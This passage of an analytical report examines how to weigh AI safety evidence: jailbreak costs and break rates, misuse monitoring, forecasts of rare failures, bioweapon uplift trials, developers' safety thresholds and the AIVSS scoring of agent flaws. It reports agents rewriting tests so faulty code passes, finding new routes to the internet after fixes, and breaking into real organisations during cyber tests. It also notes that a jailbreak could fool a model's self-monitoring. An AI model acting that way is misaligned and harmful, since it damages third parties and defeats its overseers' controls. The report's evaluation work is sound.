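Many working combinations could still exist where the researchers found none. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Since there are over 100 million combinations, the result is compatible with 300,000 working ones. The $14,200 figure is a statistical limit of this kind, and it is the same for every model and domain in which the researchers found nothing. It therefore depends on how much they tested and can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected.

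The zeros for biology are weaker evidence than the others. People who checked a sample of answers found that the automated checks had missed 33% of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. If the checks missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would appear to work on only 48 (67%) and wouldn't count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same method did find universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but it may have failed to count others.

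FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. That seems to overstate the result, since the full report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology and most of the random finds worked in a single domain. The statement does make clear that its prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and that they are not market prices.

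The results also depend on the attacker's skill. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Gemini looked 3.5 times as hard to break as Grok in the random search, but less than twice as hard for the expert. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate.

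Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, measures effort in time instead. Davies works at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers eventually broke every system they tried. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, so estimates can soon be out of date. By late November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models than the ones on FAR.AI's original leaderboard.

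Even an accurate cost isn't enough to estimate how likely a jailbreak is to be used. The difference between $58 and $14,200 would matter to a bored teenager but hardly to an intelligence agency. Attackers can also choose between models, as FAR.AI points out. If another model gives the same help for $58, few people will bother with an expensive jailbreak of Fable 5. If the other developer then fixes its safeguards, the same Fable 5 jailbreak becomes more likely to be used.

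### How often attempts succeed

A break rate is the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that also runs public jailbreaking competitions, lists these rates for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table shows three models released in November 2026. The last two columns assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | Chemical weapons, per attempt | Biological weapons, per attempt | At least one chemical break in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
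|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 44% | 95% |

A low break rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. It gives more if the developer notices failed attempts and bans the account after the tenth, which leaves the attacker a 13% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 44% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. The same break rate can therefore mean very different risks at two companies, depending on how quickly they ban attackers and how easily attackers can open new accounts.

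Real attempts aren't independent, as Gray Swan's November competition illustrates. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, an average success rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had a 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 messages would have only a 6% chance of failing every time. Most of the unsuccessful participants must have sent very few messages or had a much lower chance of success than the others, and probably both. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate for a beginner or for an expert who has found something that works.

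Break rates also don't measure motivation. Gray Swan has paid participants more than $1 million in prizes, so its competitions show what people can do when paid, but not how many would try for their own reasons or what they would do with the answers.

### What developers can see in real traffic

A developer's logs provide direct evidence of use. One way to search them is Anthropic's self-assessment method, which caught 78% of what a stronger classifier flagged on Fable 5, with 1% false positives. Each assessment records a priority score, the type of harm, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The method uses little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

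These rates are good enough to find cases for people to review, but not to measure how common misuse is. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million conversations, the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. The developer could try to correct for this with the formula

*share harmful* = (*share flagged* − *false-positive rate*) / (*detection rate* − *false-positive rate*)

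If the method flags 1.05% of conversations, the formula gives 0.05% / 77%, or about 0.065%. But if the true false-positive rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate is three times as high. A developer would get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of the flags, perhaps with more from the high-priority group.

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt persuasive enough to get past the model's safeguards might also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A separate filter is worse at interpreting context but hasn't been exposed to the same persuasion. The 78% figure doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over all the conversations the stronger classifier flagged, and detection could be much lower where a jailbreak worked. Anthropic could test this by measuring detection separately on conversations with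 successful jailbreaks.

Developers also can't monitor all of their traffic. Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November 2026 the company began a public test of a tool that looks for misuse spread over many of these customers' requests while the data stay in their own cloud. Developers can also lose the ability to monitor traffic by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. Around 50,000 people had access, and the problem lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Any misuse on those platforms during that time couldn't have been counted, though the missing logs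 aren't evidence that there was any.

Monitoring results can be hard to interpret even when monitoring works. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone copied a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, or weaker models may have been good enough. Attackers also had little time to use Fable 5, which was public for less than three months of the period the report covers, and Anthropic may have missed some cases.

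### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how likely harmful behaviour is at that larger scale. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they measure how often each prompt produces the harmful behaviour over many tries. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and looks safe in an ordinary test.

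Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to predict how high those probabilities go in a larger set. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they assume that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*d*)

where *c* and *d* are constants. They estimate these by fitting a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test, using a logarithmic scale.

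Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| One prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
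| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

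This is useful for deciding whether a rare failure needs attention before release, when a factor of ten may not change the decision. But the researchers tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original test, and a large service needs forecasts for millions of times as many prompts. They also assumed that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

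Measuring small probabilities takes many tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

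They reduced the work with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the altered version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original would give those answers 5,000 times less often, the estimate for the original is 0.5 / 5,000, or 0.01%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

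### One in a million, a billion times

Suppose a model fails harmfully on one query in a million, and people send it a billion queries. The expected number of failures is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

If the failures are independent, chance alone would rarely move the total outside 940 to 1,060. The one-in-a-million estimate is a much larger source of uncertainty. If it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day, so these failures could all happen in less than a day.

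The calculation works for failures that users trigger by accident. It still gives the right average if those failures cluster, for example because one company's software sends the same triggering phrase with every request, but the total then varies more from day to day.

An attacker who finds a prompt that works will send it again. If the prompt succeeds half the time and the attacker sends it 10,000 times, the model will give about 5,000 harmful answers, whatever its failure rate was for everyone else. If the attacker posts the prompt on a forum, there may be far more. The total depends on when somebody discovers the prompt, how many people learn of it and how quickly the developer blocks it. The original failure rate of one in a million affects only when the prompt is discovered.

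A developer can rank accidental failures by multiplying their rate by the number of queries and the harm per failure. For jailbreaks, how often a known technique works and how many people know it are better guides than the average failure rate over all traffic.

### Catastrophic misuse has no track record

Developers could eventually collect enough cases of fraud or ordinary hacking to check their estimates, but they can't wait for cases of attacks that could kill thousands of people. A few years without one would also prove little. If such attacks happened 0.75 times a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. Developers would need about 3,000 years without an attack to show from experience alone that the rate is below one in 1,000 years.

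The substitutes are also weaker when the misuse is building a weapon. A cost of $14,200 would hardly deter a group prepared to spend years on one. Monitoring may detect the misuse only after the attackers have what they need. Forecasts of rare behaviour can show how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer, but not whether someone can turn it into a weapon.

The remaining option is to divide the risk into steps and estimate each one. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could do this. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer enters the result into a quantitative model of uplift. The aim is a complete argument that the safeguards keep the risk low, which would connect red-team results to decisions. The argument depends on the accuracy of its inputs,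 some of which have to come from expert judgement.

An invented example shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Experts assess a jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons. Their central estimates are that one group a year makes a serious attempt at such a weapon, that 10% of these groups would find and use the jailbreak, and that the model's help would raise their chance of success by one percentage point. Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.1% chance of an additional attack each year.

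Suppose each estimate could be ten times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from one attack in a million years to one a year. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty falls to a factor of about 54 in each direction (10 to the power of √3), which gives an annual probability of roughly 0.002% to 5%.

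If an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the expected loss from a two-week delay is about $4 million on the central estimate, with a range from $70,000 to $200 million. Blocking a prompt pattern, which costs $100,000 and prevents 60% of the harm, is worthwhile over most of that range, while withdrawing the model, which costs $30 million, is worthwhile only near the top.

But the cost rule uses the average over all the possibilities, which depends mostly on the highest estimates. A developer that gives equal weight to 0.002%, 0.1% and 5% gets an average of 1.7% a year. The expected loss from the delay is then $65 million, which justifies withdrawal. The decision therefore depends on how much weight the developer gives the highest estimate, and there are no past cases to check that estimate against. Experts can differ widely even about a model they have all examined, as the chemists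 did when they rated Mythos 5.1.

Better testing would only partly narrow the range, because testing a model can't show how many people want to build a weapon. Even if the developer knew exactly what share of these groups would get hold of the jailbreak, the other two estimates would still leave the answer uncertain by a factor of about 26 in each direction.

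## How should evidence of misuse uplift be ranked?

In the hypothetical case of a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, experts guessed that the model would raise a group's chance of success by one percentage point. Researchers can try to measure such an increase by comparing people with and without access to the model.

A developer can confirm a jailbreak by sending the prompt again, but checking uplift means recruiting more people, because uplift is a difference between groups of people and comes with a margin of error. With uplift, there is also no prompt to block, because the help comes from the model's ordinary knowledge and skill. The usual remedy is a new layer of safeguards around the whole subject. Anthropic (2026) lists four layers it planned in 2024: access limits, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

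An uplift finding also changes the priority of other flaws. If new evidence triples the estimate of how much a model helps with biological weapons, the expected loss from every jailbreak that unlocks this help triples too. The developer should then re-rank all its unfixed jailbreaks in that area.

### Trials, expert grades and proxy tests

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The tasks modelled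 the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, only those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

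*P* is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if *P* is below 0.05. A developer that acted only on significant results would act on the last row but not the one above it, although the two rows differ only in whether dropouts and frequent absentees count as failures.

The main outcome shows no uplift, but only nine people finished all three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. A trial of this size would probably miss a doubling of the completion rate.

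Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with the models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. However, the researchers chose this pooled analysis after the trial, and the 22 steps aren't independent evidence, because people have to pass the early steps to reach the later ones.

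Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, though newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, so a developer that waits for evidence of this quality will be judging an old model.

Trials in which participants only write a plan are faster. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it examined.

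*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a later Anthropic trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants made fewer errors with Opus 4.5 than with its successor, which may only reflect noise in the averages, so the improvement with Mythos Preview also needs a margin of error.

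Expert grading is faster than a laboratory trial but depends on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the specialists needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. But it notes that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, including only three for chemical weapons, and gave no sign that it had asked outsiders to check its conclusion.

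Proxy tests use exam questions or computer tasks in place of the dangerous work. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, compared with 0.221 for experts. Some studies compare how people do on such tests with and without a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer computer tasks, typically one each.

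A developer can run proxy tests on a new model within days, but Hong and colleagues' trial shows why high scores may not lead to success in a laboratory. The tests can also understate what a model can do. On one RNA design task, for example, human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, according to the review of Mythos 5.1. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' result doesn't refute this, because their trial tested students working part-time for eight weeks, not a determined group with years to spend.

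### Uplift over what?

The size of an uplift depends on what the model is compared with. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet alone, while the virology figures come from comparing one model with another. A new model could look dangerous in the first comparison and harmless in the second.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two kinds of baseline against which a model can be compared. A fixed baseline is the set of tools available at a particular time, such as 2023. A moving baseline is whatever is available now, including other companies' models. CJS uses a moving baseline, so rediscovering Log4Shell today earns no points for capability gain.

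Suppose a novice with only the internet has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task, and each of six successive models adds two percentage points. A developer requires stronger safeguards once uplift reaches five points. The third model triggers them if the baseline is always the internet alone, but no model does if the baseline is the previous model, even though the novice's chance rises to 17%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It adds that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

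The case for a moving baseline is that restricting a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In the cost rule, the share of harm prevented by the remedy would be close to zero, but legitimate users would still lose access. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a developer may be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its competitors don't.

That argument holds for one company acting alone. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, neither can prevent much harm by restricting its own, but together they could prevent most of it. A moving baseline is therefore better for estimating what one developer's remedy would achieve this week, and a fixed baseline is better for deciding what the whole industry should do. A trial could measure uplift against both baselines by giving one group the internet, another the best existing model and a third the new model.

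Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines the two. For new kinds of weapon, it compares what people could do with a model to what they could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023. Anthropic must also acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead, but if the argument that the model adds little risk plays a major role in the decision to do so, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

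### From evidence to safeguards

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the safeguards that each dangerous capability calls for. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bounties, threat intelligence and protection of the model's weights |
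| New weapons (CB-2) | Replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to new weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 | Equally strong or stronger protection covering more uses, and advice to governments on detecting such threats early |

Neither threshold specifies a trial size, an effect or a *P* value. Anthropic says it can't yet describe in detail which tests will settle the matter, so words such as "significantly" leave much to judgement. In 2025 the company exercised that judgement cautiously, treating uncertainty as a reason to act. It switched on the first set of protections for Claude Opus 4 because, it later said, it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training.

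CB-2 is closer to requiring every condition to be met. The model must enable a well-funded team to take a weapon from design to deployment, work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A model that did most of this very well but failed at one stage might stay below the threshold, even if the team could manage that stage without help.

Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but places it below CB-2. Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

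The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the narrower wording as a reasonable main scenario. He still argues that developers should honour thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because that is the purpose of committing in advance. The change affected Fable 5's users less than it might have, since Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests anyway. But a developer that can reword a threshold while testing a model against it has more discretion than the wording suggests.

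Older versions of the policy were stricter. In 2025, Anthropic allowed itself to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards. The 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says this is because the least careful developers would set the pace if only careful ones paused.

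According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop a new weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. Multiplied together, these put the risk per attacker between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The report treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the total risk and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000, a range that would fit about ten attackers. Uplift trials mainly help estimate the chance of success. Thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low and distrusts treating 1 in 50 as the high end when the model behind it is so uncertain.

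The report rates biological risk as low but not negligible. It corrects the company's February rating from "very low" to "low", because the company had overlooked the contractor platforms where the filters were off. The rating changed without new evidence of uplift, because the risk also depends on whether the safeguards are running.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company applied to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, also mixes strict conditions with judgement. Once a risk meets all five criteria for close tracking, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's description of the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor has verifiably released a similar model without comparable protection. But it must confirm that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and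 keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

### A trial that finds +15 points, give or take 18

Suppose a trial finds that a model raises success on a dangerous laboratory task by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +33. Hong and colleagues had a similar result for growing cells, where the counts give a difference of 13.5 points and an interval from about −2 to +29. The developer could respond in very different ways.

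| Rule | What decides the matter | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | The interval includes zero | No new safeguards |
| Worst-case rule with a limit of 20 points | The top of the interval is 33 | Block the whole subject |
| Expected-loss rule | The average estimate is 15 | Add a classifier |

The significance test gives a *P* value of 0.10, or 0.051 with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used. The developer would conclude that the trial hadn't shown any uplift, even though there is about a 95% chance that the model helps at least a little, if the errors follow a bell curve and there is no other evidence. The test limits false discoveries but doesn't account for how much worse it may be to overlook a real danger. It also gives developers an incentive to run small trials, which rarely find anything significant.

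Under the worst-case rule, the developer acts as if the true uplift were 33 points. This is prudent when a mistake could be catastrophic, and it gives the developer a reason to run large trials, which have narrower intervals. But very small trials will nearly always trigger the rule. If four out of ten people succeeded with the model and four out of another ten succeeded without it, the interval would run from −43 to +43, and the developer would have to block the subject even though the model may add nothing.

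The expected-loss rule needs estimates that the trial can't provide. Suppose experts think one serious group every ten years would use the model. They also think that 15 points on this task would raise the group's chance of a successful attack by only 0.15 points, because so many other steps remain. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the model adds

0.1 × 0.0015 × $100 billion = $15 million

of expected loss a year, or $1 million for each point of uplift in the trial. A classifier that prevents 80% of this would save $12 million a year and cost $5 million, including the harmless requests it blocks. Blocking the whole subject would save $14.25 million but cost $20 million. The developer should therefore add the classifier and leave the rest of the subject open.

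The classifier is worth its cost if the true uplift is above 6.25 points, a value well inside the interval. The developer's expectation before the trial can therefore change the decision. If earlier research had led it to expect about 3 points, with a standard deviation of 5, combining that with the new result would give an estimate of 5.7 points. The classifier would then save $4.6 million, slightly less than it costs. Results like Hong and colleagues' could justify a modest expectation, although they concern older models. A developer eager to release a model has a reason to choose a low figure, so it should write the figure down before the trial.

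A larger trial would help, but perhaps less than expected. If success rose from 40% to 55%, an interval this wide implies about 58 people in each group. The same difference would just reach significance with 84 in each group, and halving the interval's width would take about 230 in each. Waiting eight weeks for the new result would also add about $2.3 million of expected loss, at $15 million a year. The developer could add the classifier while the second trial runs and loosen it if the uplift turns out to be small.

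## How should failures of AI agents be ranked when there is no attacker?

Jailbreaks and misuse uplift are dangerous because of what a malicious person might do with a model. But an agent can also cause harm while carrying out an ordinary task for an honest user. It may delete the wrong files, cheat on a test instead of solving it, or break into a real company's computers during a hacking exercise. Most triage rules from software security are based on what attackers know and can do, so they don't help much with ranking these failures.

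### Questions that assume an attacker

For an agentic failure, the nearest equivalent of being listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is that the failure has already happened in real use. But whether a failure meets this test mostly depends on where the developer found it, because every failure found in customers' logs has happened in real use, while one found only in a laboratory may not have. The test also ignores severity, so an agent that once misnamed a file and an agent that wiped a hospital's records would both count as "active".

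Discoverability, one of the four axes of CJS, is even less relevant here. An agentic failure happens whenever the agent meets the conditions that cause it, so keeping reports of it secret doesn't make it rarer.

Past frequency is a better guide to accidental failures than to jailbreaks, but agents can get around a fix, as attackers do. In early July 2026, OpenAI closed weaknesses that its agents had exploited during cybersecurity tests, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different weakness. They had the same tasks to complete, so they still had a reason to look for other routes after one was blocked.

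### Five quantities to use instead

A developer can estimate the expected harm from an agentic failure before the next scheduled fix as

*expected harm* = *n* × *f* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

where *n* is the number of runs, *f* is the share of runs in which the agent starts the harmful action, *d* is the chance that someone or something stops it in time, and *L* is the loss if nothing does. The loss depends mainly on the agent's permissions and on whether anyone can undo the damage.

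| Quantity | What the developer has to find out | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per run | How often does the agent start the harmful action? | Retraining, clearer instructions |
| Number of runs | How many runs will meet the conditions before the fix? | Switching off the feature for some users |
| Permissions | What can the agent reach or change, including access it could get for itself? | Removing tools, passwords or internet access |
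| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the damage, and at what cost? | Backups, delays before deletions and payments |
| Chance of being caught in time | How often does a person or monitor stop the action before it does harm? | Human approval, monitors that can block actions |

A hypothetical coding agent sometimes rewrites a test so that faulty code passes and, very rarely, deletes a customer's live data. The table shows the expected harm over a million runs.

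| | Cheats on a test | Deletes data, no backup | Deletes data, with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 8% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Failures in a million runs | 80,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Caught in time | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per failure not caught | $20 | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm | $160,000 | $2.5 million | $50,000 |

Without backups, deleting data is a more urgent problem than cheating, although it is 8,000 times rarer. The developer can reverse that order by turning on backups, without changing the model. That may take a day, while retraining an agent to stop deleting data could take weeks, and it would be hard to confirm that such a rare failure had become rarer.

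### AIVSS adds the agent to the score

The main published attempt to score agents' flaws is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion also lists 0.8 as the version in mid-2026.

AIVSS assumes that an agent's abilities make an ordinary software flaw worse. An analyst first gives the flaw a CVSS version 4.0 base score, then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column shows the values for one of OWASP's own examples, in which a programming mistake leaves several agents' logs incomplete or wrong.

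| Factor | What earns a full point | Logging example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad and powerful tools | 1 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its actions | 0 |
| Context | Bases its decisions on broad information about its surroundings | 0 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very differently from run to run, with weak guardrails | 1 |
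| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memories from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross into other customers' accounts | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools, or write and run code | 0.5 |

The factors add up to 6.5. They determine how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the system fills:

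*AARS* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (*factor total* / 10) × *threat multiplier*

*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *AARS*) × *mitigation factor*

AARS stands for Agentic AI Risk Score. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. OWASP gives the logging mistake a CVSS score of 5.3, the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. AARS is therefore 4.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.96. Adding this to the CVSS score gives 8.26, which rounds to 8.3 and moves the flaw from Medium to High.

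This example has no attacker, so the threat multiplier doesn't really apply. If the analyst decided there was no known exploit, the score would be 6.8 and the flaw would stay at Medium.

The factors also do little to rank several flaws in one agent. If they describe the agent, as most of OWASP's definitions do, every flaw in it gets the same factor total. If the multipliers are also the same, the formula ranks the flaws in the same order as CVSS and only narrows the gaps between their scores. With the values from the logging example, CVSS scores of 2 and 8 become 7.0 and 9.3. A flaw with no impact, which CVSS scores as 0, would get 9.7 in an agent with all ten factors at their maximum.

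This squeezing is visible in OWASP's ten worked examples. CVSS rates three of them Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, so a team using AIVSS would have seven of the ten tied for top priority.

AIVSS covers permissions fairly well, through its factors for tools and identity. It does not account for the rate of failure, the number of runs or reversibility, although OWASP writes that agents call for a shift from exploitability to probability. It also lowers the score too little when a failure is caught in time. If an approval step stopped 99% of the harm, a score of 9 would fall only to 6, because the multiplier for protections cannot go below 0.67. OWASP calls this minimum provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

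OWASP's advice on remedies is more useful than its score. When the agent's abilities account for most of the score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring more human oversight, because patching the flaw will not reduce the risk much. OWASP is also drafting SSVC-style decision trees to turn the severity bands into decisions. Those trees could account for reversibility, which the formula omits.

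### How three organisations handled real incidents

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that agents had acted against real targets during cybersecurity tests. In each case, someone had switched off the filters that normally limit such activity, to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve test problems. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into three organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs.

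| | Harm | Time to discovery | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took passwords and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories | Eight days from the start of the breach to the alert, and another day to connect it with Hugging Face | Blocked the test the day after the alert; stopped all use of the main model involved five days later |
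| Anthropic | Agents got into three organisations' systems, reached several hundred rows of real data, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | About three months for the earliest case | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day the review began; told those affected four days later |
| AISI | None found; an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it | Up to three days | Stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert |

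None of the three appears to have graded its incident on a published scale such as CVSS or AIVSS. Anthropic later rated aspects of each model's behaviour from red to green and called these ratings subjective. OpenAI is developing its own severity levels, which will determine who has to respond and how.

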